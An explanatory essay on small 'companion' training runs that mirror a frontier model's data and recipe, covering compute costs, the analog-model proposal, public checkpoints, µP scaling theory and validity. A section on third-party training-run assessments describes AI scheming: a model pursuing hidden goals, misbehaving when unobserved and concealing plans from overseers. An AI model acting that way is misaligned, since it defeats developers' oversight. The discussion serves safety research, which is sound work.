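# Small companion training runs on the same data as a frontier model

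## What a companion run is and the terms needed to discuss it

A companion run is a small, cheap training run that copies a large one so that researchers can study how the large model developed. Developers train each of their biggest language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, only once. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single run now takes tens of thousands of processors. Nobody repeats such a run to see how different random choices would have changed the result. A companion run uses the same data and recipe as the large run, called the target run, but with a model small enough that researchers can afford ten or twenty repetitions. Its value depends on upward transfer, which means that a finding made on the small model also holds for the large one.

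### How a language model is trained

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. The pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Inside the function sit adjustable numbers, the parameters or weights, and pretraining is the long first stage of training that sets them. (Later stages turn the result into an assistant that follows instructions.)

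The weights start at random values. The training program runs a batch of text through the model and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the batch. The program then works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in that direction. One such update is a step, and the batch size, B, is the number of tokens used in each step. A run of S steps uses D = B × S tokens.

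*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a technical report from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a run of 25 trillion tokens with about 25 million tokens per batch, or roughly a million steps. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, followed a schedule that raised it over the first 200 billion tokens, held it at its peak for most of the run, and lowered it to a hundredth of the peak over the last 5 trillion. The loss falls unevenly over such a run. In the 7.1-trillion-token run behind the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), it dropped sharply early on and then fell slowly to about 1.7, which (in natural logarithms) means a typical probability of about 18% for the correct next token.

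A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. The Pythia models, an open family made for research on training, have 154 checkpoints each: one before training starts, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and then one every thousand steps until step 143,000. The early checkpoints are deliberately close together because so much changes in the first few hundred steps.

A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is not equivalent to a finished short run, because its learning rate has not yet come down. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found that the loss at an intermediate point is higher than the loss of a model whose schedule ended there. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) gets around this by saving checkpoints along one run and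 continuing training from each with a falling learning rate, so that a single run stands in for several shorter ones.

### Seeds, and the cost of a run

Random choices in training come from a number generator, and its starting number, the seed, determines everything it produces. The seed mainly determines the initial weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) retrained five small Pythia models with nine new seeds each. A new seed also changed the contents of the training sequences, because the software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length.

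Why do two runs of one recipe end up different? Every step starts from wherever the previous step left the weights. A different start or a different first batch gives a different first update, and from then on every later correction applies to a different model. Many settings of the weights also predict text about equally well, so nothing forces two runs towards the same one. Fixing the seed does not remove all the variation either: König and colleagues allow for some that nobody controls, and parallel processors can add up the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. (They also count the seed as part of the recipe. For repeated runs it is more convenient to let "recipe" mean everything except the seed.)

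The cost of a run follows from a simple rule that goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations for N parameters. Working out the corrections takes about twice as much again, 4N. Over D tokens the total is

C ≈ 6ND

where C counts single arithmetic operations, usually abbreviated FLOPs. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ of them. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, needed about 5.9 × 10²³. The small run is 70 times smaller in both respects and so about 4,900 times cheaper, and this square is what makes companion runs thinkable at all.

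The rule is less accurate for small models. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding weights, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, out of N. In a model with 12 layers of width 768 and their vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the embedding matrix holds about 39 million weights, compared with 85 million in the rest of the model. In a model with 80 layers of width 8,192, it holds under 1% of the total. Leaving it out can systematically bias estimates for small models, including those trained in companion runs. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) discusses this bias.

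### Developmental questions

A developmental question is about when, in what order or by what route a model acquires a property. For example, at what point in training can the model first add three-digit numbers? Does it learn grammatical agreement before or after it learns to copy a name from earlier in a passage? Does a stretch of bad text in the first few per cent of the run make the finished model more likely to comply with a harmful request?

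The finished model cannot answer any of these questions, because training overwrites the weights at every step and quite different histories can produce models that perform equally well. Checkpoints from the target run help much more. They show when the model learned arithmetic and which of the two language skills it learned first in that run. They do not show whether a run with another seed would have had the same timing, and they are almost no help with the question about the bad text.

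It is hard to tell why a skill appears during a large run, partly because so much else happens during training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that while training DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large Chinese model, the developers raised the batch size, lengthened the training sequences from 4,000 tokens to a million in stages, switched to a sparser form of attention (the mechanism that relates tokens to one another) and finally lowered the learning rate. The loss also spiked suddenly during the training of the V4 models, and the developers returned to earlier checkpoints to try to recover. If a skill appears shortly after one of these changes, the change may have produced it, but the skill may also have been due at about that time anyway, or have come early in this run by luck.

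König and colleagues write the quantity one would like to know as

τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ is the recipe, a is a change to it, ∅ means no change, and y is the outcome. E is an average, so τ is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. One training run gives a single sample for one of the two averages. Even one run with the change and one without it wouldn't show whether the difference between them is larger than different seeds alone would produce.

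A single run can still help answer some causal questions. König and colleagues describe designs that treat the documents within one run as the subjects of an experiment. The researcher includes some documents in the training set, leaves others out, and compares how well the model predicts the two groups. This works tolerably for memorisation, although all the documents act on the same weights and so affect each other. It does not work for an event that affects the whole run, because then there is only one subject. With ten companion runs that include the event and ten that leave it out, a researcher can estimate τ properly, but only for the small model.

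### Three meanings of "same data"

The definition of a companion run contains the phrase "the same data", and people use it for at least three arrangements.

In the strictest sense of "same data", the companion processes the same tokens in the same order as the target. This requires the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the same packing into sequences, and it rules out changing the data seed, which would reshuffle everything. The updates can still differ, because the two runs may use different batch sizes. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two Japanese models trained on the same mixture of sources for the same total of 10.5 trillion tokens. In the first phase, the smaller model used half the larger one's batch size, so it took twice as many steps over the same amount of text.

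In the second arrangement, the companion trains on a smaller sample from the same mixture, with the same proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other data. Scaling ladders, which are series of small models that developers use to forecast a large one, usually work this way. In the third, the companion also trains on a sample, but the researcher chooses the sample's size so that the companion gets as many tokens per parameter as the target.

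One target in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was OLMo 2 7B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 3.95 trillion tokens. The smallest model on the paper's ladder had 190 million parameters, and its shortest run used 3.8 billion tokens. The table uses these sizes to show what that small model would get under each arrangement, with training compute estimated by the 6ND rule. The last column is for a passage that occurs 1,000 times in the target's data.

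| Run | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Share of target's compute | Expected occurrences of the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 6.9B parameters | 3.95 trillion | about 570 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 190M, all of the target's tokens | 3.95 trillion | about 20,800 | 2.8% | 1,000 |
| 190M, small sample | 3.8 billion | 20 | 0.003% | about 1 |
| 190M, target's tokens per parameter | 109 billion | about 570 | 0.08% | about 28 |

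If the small model trains on all the target's tokens, it gets 36 times as many tokens per parameter as the target did. If it instead matches the target's tokens per parameter, it trains on the passage 28 times rather than 1,000. A companion run can't match both because the token count D and the ratio D/N cannot both stay fixed while the parameter count N changes. Which one to match should depend on the question under study. It seems better to preserve the number of exposures when studying how models learn rare facts, and tokens per parameter when studying what happens late in training, when a model has little room left to improve.

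Runs that use "the same recipe" share a rule for setting values such as batch size and learning rate. König and colleagues call this rule a scaling recipe. The values themselves can differ between runs because good values depend on model size. Bhagia and colleagues, for example, deliberately gave their smallest model an eighth of the target's batch size and about three times its peak learning rate.

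Developers' own small models rarely settle the matter, because developers choose run lengths for other reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues found that about 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla amount, was best for reaching the lowest loss with a given amount of compute. Developers have since gone far beyond that. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes that Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the Chinchilla amount. Developers exceed it most with small models. In the Trinity family, described in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the smallest model received 10 trillion tokens and the largest 17 trillion. That is about 10,000 tokens per active parameter for the smallest model and 1,300 for the largest.

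These are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, so the N in the 6ND rule counts only those active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had about 670 training tokens per active parameter but only 21 per total parameter. Someone planning a companion for such a model must first decide which ratio to match, and there is no standard choice.

### Proxy, distilled and shadow models

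Several other kinds of small model are related to a large one, and the terms for them overlap. A proxy model is a small model that developers use in place of a large one to choose data or settings. They train versions with different data or settings, compare the final scores and keep the choice that scored best. König and colleagues define the term more broadly, as any model trained by the original recipe with much less compute, and by that definition a companion is a proxy too. But developers train a companion to study its training history, so they save many checkpoints and repeat the run even when they have no data or settings to choose between.

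A distilled model learns from the outputs of a larger, finished model. DistilGPT2, for instance, has 82 million parameters and was trained under the supervision of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 (*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024). Such a model may behave much like its teacher, but its training starts after the teacher's has ended and is poor evidence about how the teacher developed. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want frontier developers to release "analog models" that would train on the frontier model's data and then be distilled from it. Strictly speaking, the released model would not be a companion, though a checkpoint from before the distillation could serve as one.

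"Shadow model" would be a natural name for a companion, but the term already has another meaning in privacy research. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) wanted to determine whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training set of a model they could only query. They trained several shadow models to imitate this target, using similar data that did not overlap with the target's training set. Because they knew which records each shadow model had trained on, they could train another model to distinguish typical outputs for training records from outputs for records outside the training set, and then apply it to the target.

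Researchers now also use the term "reference models". Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a fixed pool of documents. Like companion runs, reference models repeat one recipe many times. But a membership inference attack requires the training documents to differ from run to run, and it normally uses reference models with the same architecture as the target model, whereas companion runs keep the data mixture fixed and vary the model size.

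## What has been proposed and what it would cost

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for companion runs with many seeds and many checkpoints. The closest proposal would require every frontier developer to release a small model related to each large one. Other researchers want more use of existing public checkpoints, or want developers to let outsiders examine checkpoints from the frontier model's own training run.

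### Analog models

Upadhyay and colleagues at the AI company Martian proposed at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference that any laboratory releasing a frontier model should also have to release a smaller "analog model". The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters, or 5 to 50 billion for a frontier model with a trillion. The laboratory would train the analog on identical data, with the same objectives and a closely matching architecture, and then post-train it by distillation from the frontier model.

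The laboratory would have one to three months after deploying the frontier model to publish the analog under a permissive licence. It would also have to publish a model card, a general description of the training data, and the training or distillation scripts (or equivalent documentation). After a voluntary first year, regulators could fine laboratories that did not comply or suspend their future releases, relying on US export-control law and the EU AI Act.

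The case for the mandate is partly political. Upadhyay and colleagues blame the failure of several earlier safety measures, including California's bill SB 1047, on the complaint that these measures would slow innovation. They expect less resistance to a small open model because it would help safety researchers and give startups something to build on. They also cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that companies do less research than society would want, because ideas are easy to copy and the company that pays for the research gets only part of the benefit.

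The mandate also depends on the claim that safety methods developed on the analog will work on the frontier model. The main evidence comes from experiments with steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. In those experiments the larger model was at most about eight times the size of the smaller one, while the proposed size cap implies a gap of 20 to 200 times. The experiments also used fully trained models, so they provide little evidence about whether small and large models acquire their abilities in the same order.

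Upadhyay and colleagues respond to the worry about trade secrets by arguing that the wide size range would hide the frontier model's exact size and that laboratories would describe their data only in general terms. They compare the mandate with US rules on generic drugs, under which manufacturers disclose formulas and trial results. But those disclosures help competitors after a patent expires, whereas an analog would come out within three months of the product it resembles. Outsiders could also learn something about the data by running membership inference attacks on the analog's weights.

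The proposed safeguards against misuse are the delay, a security evaluation before release and guidelines that could require output filtering. Filtering would be hard to enforce, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them without a filter. The reply to concerns about lost revenue is that analogs would be too weak to compete with the frontier product. The supporting example is Meta's Llama family, which more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies have used, reportedly without measurable harm to Meta's commercial revenue. But Meta published the Llama models as main models, not as small copies of a secret one, so they are good evidence that researchers will use open weights but weak evidence about whether findings from small models carry over to larger ones. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behaviours may appear only at frontier scale, and they call for more research.

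For developmental questions, the more serious problem is that the release list includes neither intermediate checkpoints nor repeated runs with other seeds. Outsiders would get one finished model that had already been through distillation, and they could not train the missing runs themselves because the laboratory would not have to publish its data. Adding checkpoints to the list would cost little. The cost estimate assumes that the laboratory trains the analog from scratch before distilling into it, so checkpoints from the first stage could exist anyway.

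### Testing the price of an analog

Upadhyay and colleagues put the cost of an 8-billion-parameter analog at $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier training budget.

| Step | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 5,700 | $70,053 |
| Distillation from the frontier model | 1,000 | $12,290 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 700 | $8,603 |
| Hosting and downloads for three years | – | $1,813 |
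| Total | 7,400 | $92,759 |

The price works out at $12.29 per GPU-hour, which is what Amazon's cloud service charged customers without a long-term contract. The estimate doesn't state how many tokens the 5,700 hours would cover, but the 6ND rule gives an idea. Suppose that each processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly 40% of the theoretical peak of NVIDIA's H100 chip. Then

5,700 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 8.2 × 10²¹ operations

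and dividing by 6 × 8 × 10⁹ gives about 170 billion tokens. That is some 21 tokens per parameter, close to the Chinchilla amount, and a perfectly sensible budget for a small research model. It is nowhere near a frontier corpus. If the frontier model trained on 20 trillion tokens, the analog would process less than 1% of them.

Training the 8-billion-parameter model on all 20 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10²³ operations, or about 670,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $8.2 million at the same hourly price. A developer with its own processors would pay much less per hour. At an illustrative $2 per hour, the total would be about $1.3 million. But a lower hourly price also makes the frontier run cheaper, so the analog's share of the cost stays the same.

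The proposal's own definition rules out the 0.1% figure. By the 6ND rule, an analog with 0.5% to 5% of the parameters, trained on all of the tokens, needs roughly 0.5% to 5% of the compute. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge this proportionality in a note to their estimate, but respond that the analog can share data annotation, training pipelines and other infrastructure with the frontier run. Sharing these would save staff time but would not reduce the GPU-hours, which make up 98% of their total.

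Mixture-of-experts models complicate the size cap further, because the proposal does not specify whether the cap applies to total or active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 32 times as many total parameters as active ones. A dense analog with 5% of its total parameters would use all of them for every token, about 1.6 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses, so training it on the same tokens would take more compute than training the frontier model. The cap makes sense only if it applies to active parameters or if the analog is also a mixture-of-experts model.

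A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can afford a few million for a small analog trained on the same data. But an analog can't both use "identical training data" and cost "under $100,000," so a regulator would have to choose between the two.

### Studying checkpoints that are already public

Researchers can study development without any new law if they are content with models whose training history is public. Naomi Saphra, a specialist in how language models change during training, urged them to do so in 2023. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, she asks anyone who analyses a trained model to repeat the analysis on several intermediate checkpoints, and she recommends Pythia and MultiBERTs, among others, as sources. (MultiBERTs is a set of repeated runs of BERT, an early Google language model.)

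Saphra argues by analogy with biology that parts of a trained network may be leftovers from an earlier stage of training, like the human tailbone, which makes little sense without knowledge of evolution. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she gives the example of image classifiers in which some neurons respond strongly only to one class, such as cats. The classifiers performed better when researchers prevented these neurons from developing during training, even though the neurons look essential.

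Her own work shows why one needs multiple seeds as well as checkpoints. She recounts in The Gradient that her coauthors trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds, and the results fell into distinct clusters that generalised differently to new examples. Training might have had two possible outcomes, or some runs might have been slower and would eventually have joined the better cluster. The team could not tell which from the finished models, so it looked at checkpoints. Models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some other models did move to the better cluster. The team needed several seeds to see the clusters at all, and checkpoints to rule out slower training as the explanation.

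*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) applies this approach to Pythia. It tracks how attention heads that attend to the previous token develop during pretraining, across several random seeds of four model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Few models can be studied this way, because most developers publish neither models trained with extra seeds nor pretraining checkpoints. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that access to more than one training run is especially rare for large models.

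Public model suites are useful for general questions about language models, but less so for questions about a particular model, because their data and training recipes differ from that model's. For example, researchers can't use Pythia, which was trained on about 300 billion tokens, to find out how a bad batch of documents affected a frontier model trained on a different corpus. A companion run would fill that gap, but only the developer or someone with the developer's data could do one.

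### Assessing the real run

The main alternative to a companion run is to examine the frontier model itself. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argues in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that outside experts should examine how each frontier model developed during post-training. Its main concern is scheming, by which it means an AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend and hiding this from them.

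A finished model could escape detection if it misbehaved only when nobody was likely to notice and its reasoning was too obscure for researchers to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier checkpoint might be easier to catch because it might still write out its plans in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before an answer. Later training might hide those plans. Apollo Research is "very uncertain" whether scheming would be much easier to detect midway through training, but considers it likely and argues that even a plausible chance justifies assessing models then.

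The proposal distinguishes three levels of access. In a checkpoint evaluation, assessors test intermediate checkpoints without seeing the training data. A data inspection covers post-training material, including example answers, reinforcement-learning tasks and the model's recorded attempts at them. (In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.) In a process review, the developer documents what it noticed during training and how it responded, for example by returning to an earlier checkpoint or adding a dataset. The process review matters because a developer who repeatedly removes reasoning that looks bad may end up with a model whose reasoning only appears sound.

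Laboratories would give outsiders access to some of their most valuable secrets. Apollo Research points out that a dataset is valuable mostly in bulk, so a laboratory can protect it by keeping the analysis on its own machines and limiting how much anyone can copy out. An algorithmic trick may fit into a sentence, so the only real protection for it is a confidentiality agreement. Apollo therefore suggests starting with an outdated run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. The expected delay is small, since assessors could work while training continued.

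Assessing checkpoints of the target model has an advantage over a companion run because the findings don't have to be extrapolated from a smaller model. If a checkpoint schemes, the target schemed at that point. A model with 1 billion parameters may be incapable of scheming at any point in its training, in which case even ten runs with different seeds would reveal nothing about scheming.

The assessors cannot see how the run would have gone if the developer had trained the model differently. If a worrying habit appears after the developer adds a dataset, they may find examples of the habit in the data, which would be strong evidence that the dataset caused it. If they find none, they can only suspect the dataset, because they have just one run to examine. A companion could help if small models can show the habit at all, because the developer could repeat the companion run with and without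 the dataset. The proposal also does not cover pretraining, which is where much of the interest in companions lies.

### What laboratories do at present

No frontier laboratory seems to have said publicly that it trains repeated companions of a particular target model for safety research. This is weak evidence about what happens internally, because laboratories train many small models that they never write about, and a sentence on the subject could easily have been missed in a long technical report.

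OpenAI has described two practices that come fairly close to companion runs. In August 2026 it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and used smaller-scale training to help decide whether to go ahead. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company wanted to assess how models behaved, check its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". OpenAI's announcement gives no sizes or number of seeds, and it concerns reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

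The other example is a controlled experiment from March 2026. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Korbak, Raymond and colleagues imitated a production pipeline on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They tested whether adding stories about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs after pretraining would affect the model's later behavior. One run received 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs act well, another received the same number in which AIs act badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same reasoning training.

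This experiment has most of what a companion run needs, including a realistic recipe and a comparison group, but it lacks a named target and repeated seeds. On many tests, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs sometimes behaved better than the one trained on documents about good ones. OpenAI tentatively suggests that both kinds of document make the subject of AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model. With only one run per condition, ordinary variation between seeds could also explain some of these differences. A few more runs of each kind would help to tell the two explanations apart.

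### A worked example

The table compares a hypothetical target with companions of 1 billion parameters, using the speed and hourly price assumed above for the analog. The target has 300 billion parameters, all active, and 20 trillion training tokens, so its training takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations by the 6ND rule. The companions are slightly below the minimum size for an analog of this target, which would be 1.5 billion parameters.

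| Runs | Tokens per run | Total operations | Share of target's compute | Cost at $12.29 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 300B parameters | 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 100% | $307 million |
| One 1B companion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 0.33% | $1.0 million |
| Ten 1B companions | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.3% | $10 million |
| Ten 1B companions, target's tokens per parameter | 67 billion | 4.0 × 10²¹ | 0.011% | $34,000 |
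| Ten 1B companions, Chinchilla amount | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.003% | $10,000 |

The compute required depends on the number of tokens and the size of the companions. Training ten companions on 20 billion tokens each would cost about as much as a used car, and a university group could pay for that if it had the data. Training ten on the full corpus would take 3.3% of the target's compute. A frontier developer could supply that much, but somebody would have to justify it over other uses of the same processors. Larger companions quickly become difficult to justify. Ten seeds of an 8-billion-parameter companion, each trained on the full corpus, would use 27% of the target's compute.

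Storage is a much smaller expense. At 2 bytes per weight, one checkpoint of the target takes 600 gigabytes. If the developer followed Pythia's schedule and kept 154 of them, they would occupy about 92 terabytes. The ten companions together would need about 3 terabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, the target's checkpoints would cost around $22,000 a year to keep.

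These figures cover only the weights, which are enough for testing a checkpoint. To resume training properly, the developer must also save the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that tracks running averages for every weight. Together, the weights and optimizer state commonly take 12 bytes per weight. At that size, the 154 checkpoints would fill about 550 terabytes and cost about $130,000 a year to store, still less than a thousandth of the price of the run.

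So the cost of storage hardly explains why outsiders cannot study dense checkpoints of frontier models. Secrecy and the work of testing each checkpoint are likelier reasons. Training again with new seeds is far more expensive. Ten repetitions of the target run would cost $3 billion at the price in the table, and no plausible saving would bring that within a research budget.

A developer could repeat only part of the target run. Pythia's schedule has 143 equal intervals after the start, and a developer with saved optimizer states could rerun one of them with changed data using 0.7% of the target's compute, about as much as two full-corpus companions use. This would suit a question about a specific event late in training. To study early development, the developer could restart the full-size model with a new seed and stop after 1% of the tokens. König and colleagues call this under-training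 and treat it as another kind of proxy. Ten such starts would use 10% of the target's compute. They avoid the jump from a small model to the full-size one but can't show anything that happens later, and a shortened run has to keep the original learning-rate schedule to match the beginning of the long one.

### When an inference from small to large is valid

A cheap experiment is useful only if its result applies to the frontier model. König and colleagues use four kinds of validity from the social sciences to assess whether it does, and companion runs do well on most of them.

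Statistical validity means that the estimate is not just noise. For companions it depends mainly on money, since researchers can get a more reliable average by training more seeds. Internal validity means that the estimate reflects a real cause. Companions have it when the two groups of runs differ only in the change under study.

An experiment has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Using a small model does not usually threaten this, because the researcher can keep the original intervention and measure, but taking shortcuts does. A 1-billion-parameter model may score no better than chance on a difficult test, so the researcher may measure its loss on the correct answers instead. Another shortcut is to add the data by fine-tuning a finished model. König and colleagues warn that this has misled privacy research. Fine-tuning often repeats examples several times, whereas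 a model in pretraining may see them once and then forget them, so fine-tuning experiments exaggerate how much private text a model will leak.

The real difficulty is external validity, which is the formal counterpart of upward transfer. In the notation of the previous section, with ψ for the target's recipe and ψ′ for the companion's, König and colleagues state the condition as

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′)

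The change a must have the same average effect on the outcome y in both models. This condition is strict, and a weaker one is enough for many questions. A developer who wants to know whether a dataset makes a model more deceptive may only need the effect to have the same direction at both sizes. If the effect changes with size in a regular way, as the best learning rate does, researchers can fit a curve to several small sizes and extend it to the target. This still assumes external validity, because the curve may not continue to the target size.

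König and colleagues consider inference from small models to large ones especially doubtful for emergent behaviour and after a change of recipe. Emergent behaviour is by definition absent below a certain scale, so companions smaller than that can't show when it develops or what would prevent it. As for recipe changes, several studies report that scaling laws for model and dataset size hold only while the composition of the data stays the same, and other work finds that comparisons using small models can select the wrong dataset once other training settings change. A companion trained with the target's own data and recipe is less exposed to this second problem than an unrelated public model.

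Training more small models cannot settle the question either. No matter how many seeds give the same result at 1 billion parameters, they don't directly show what happens at 300 billion. König and colleagues conclude that somebody has to check at a larger scale. They add that confidence can also come from theory and from a record of which kinds of finding have held up before.

Some forecasts can be checked without a second large run. If the ten companions all learn one skill before another, a researcher can publish that order as a forecast for the target and then test the target's saved checkpoints. The opposite order would refute the forecast, but the predicted order would support it only modestly, because a guess between two orders is right half the time. A forecast about the order of twenty skills would be a much harder test. The target's checkpoints are less help for checking a forecast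 about the effect of a dataset, because they all come from a run that included it. The developer would need to train larger models with and without the dataset. At 10 billion parameters on the full corpus, each would take 3.3% of the target's compute, as much as all ten small companions together.

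## Theory: when a small network should train like a large one

Theory gives some reason to expect a small model to train like a large one, and the best-developed part of that theory concerns width. Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers, called features, into another, and the length of the list is the network's width. The largest GPT-3 model had a width of 12,288, whereas a model with about a billion parameters usually has a width of around 2,000. Theory gives rules for setting up a narrow network and a wide one so that their features change at the same rate during training. The two networks may still learn different things, or learn the same things in a different order.

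### Why width changes training

*Tensor Programs V* (2022), the paper that turned this theory into a practical method, explains the problem with a tiny network. It multiplies an input x by n weights U to get n features, then multiplies each feature by a second weight V and adds up the results:

f(x) = (V₁U₁ + V₂U₂ + … + VₙUₙ) x

Under the usual settings, each U starts as a random number with variance 1, and each V starts as a random number with variance 1/n. The products have random signs and largely cancel, so the output starts at about the same size whatever the width.

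Now take one training step with a learning rate of 1. Each V changes by θU and each U by θV, where θ depends on the input and the error. Apart from a small term in θ², the output changes by

θ (ΣU² + ΣV²) x ≈ θ (n + 1) x

Squares are never negative, so the terms don't cancel. The output moves by about 257θx at width 256 and about 4,097θx at width 4,096, so the same learning rate produces a step about 16 times as large.

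Dividing the learning rate by n stops the output change from growing with width, but it makes the first layer learn too slowly. The n in the formula comes from training V and the 1 from training U. After the division, V contributes θx at either width, but U contributes only θx/256 in the narrow network and θx/4,096 in the wide one. *Tensor Programs V* reports the same imbalance in transformers, the networks behind modern language models. The output scores and attention scores changed more in wider models, while the word embeddings changed by the same amount at every width, so no single learning rate suits all these layers.

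### The maximal update parameterization

The maximal update parameterization, or µP, sets the initial variance and learning rate separately for each type of layer. In the tiny network, V starts with variance 1/n² and has a learning rate of 1/n, while U has a learning rate of n. Each layer then contributes about θx to the change in the output, so the total is about 2θx at both width 256 and width 4,096.

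Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, derive the general rule from two requirements. A typical feature should have a size of about 1, and a training step should change it by an amount that does not depend on width. A list of n numbers of size 1 has length √n, in the sense of the square root of the sum of squares. A weight matrix W that turns n_in features into n_out features must therefore stretch a vector of length √n_in to about √n_out. The same goes for each update ΔW. The most a matrix can stretch any vector is its spectral norm, written ‖W‖, so the condition is

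‖W‖ ∼ √(n_out / n_in) and ‖ΔW‖ ∼ √(n_out / n_in)

This works only if the weights and their updates stretch real inputs by close to the maximum amount. A gradient step on a single example stretches that example's features by exactly the maximum, because the step is built from those features and lines up with them. Random initial weights come close as long as the layer's output is at least as wide as its input.

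Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimizer that moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. In a hidden layer of width n, the contributions of the random initial weights partly cancel, so their sum grows only with √n, and the weights' standard deviation should fall as 1/√n. The updates align with the features, so their contributions add up without canceling, and the learning rate should fall as 1/n. The table applies the µP rules to a network tuned at width 256 and widened to 4,096, with an illustrative learning rate of 0.008.

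| Weights | Initial standard deviation, width 256 → 4,096 | Adam learning rate, width 256 → 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Input (embeddings) | no change | 0.008 → 0.008 |
| Hidden layers | 0.0625 → 0.0156 | 0.008 → 0.0005 |
| Output layer | 0.0625 → 0.0039 | 0.008 → 0.0005 |

The usual settings would start the wide network's output layer at 0.0156, four times too high, and use the same learning rate for every layer. Transformers also need a change to how they scale attention scores.

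The best learning rate carries over for much the same reason that averages converge in statistics. The best multiplier c for a sum of n random numbers depends on n. But if we write c as α/√n, the scaled sum approaches a fixed bell curve as n grows, and the best α approaches a fixed value. Under µP, the base learning rate corresponds to α, so a developer can search for it on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one.

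In *Tensor Programs V*, the best learning rate for a simple image classifier shifted about tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192 under the usual settings, but did not shift under µP. The largest test tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. The search took 7% as much compute as the large run, and the resulting model beat the published GPT-3 model of the same size. The small model's settings were clearly good, but the test can't show how much of the gain came from µP, because the two large models used different forms of attention and the µP model needed higher numerical precision to stop it diverging.

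A learning rate that transfers from a small model to a large one is weak evidence that the two models develop alike. If the small model learned the same function as the large one, nobody would need to train the large one. *Tensor Programs V* points out that the best settings must therefore stabilise at widths where the learned functions still differ, but it does not explain why this happens.

### Comparing whole training histories

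Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested the stronger claim directly in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained µP networks of many widths on the same data. Throughout training, they compared the networks' losses, predictions on individual test examples, internal features and, for transformers, attention patterns.

How wide a network had to be to behave like much wider ones depended on the task. On CIFAR-5m, a set of about 5 million small images, networks of width 128 came close for a full pass through the data. Early in training, even the small jumps in loss caused by particular batches matched. ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, needed a width of about 512. Four-layer transformers needed a width of about 4,000 for a single pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with roughly 100 million words.

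That last figure is discouraging for companions, because a billion-parameter model has about half that width and a frontier corpus of 20 trillion tokens is about 200,000 times as long. On the harder tasks, the narrow networks matched the wide ones at first and then gradually fell behind, and the wider a network was, the longer it kept up. A companion should therefore be most reliable about the beginning of a run.

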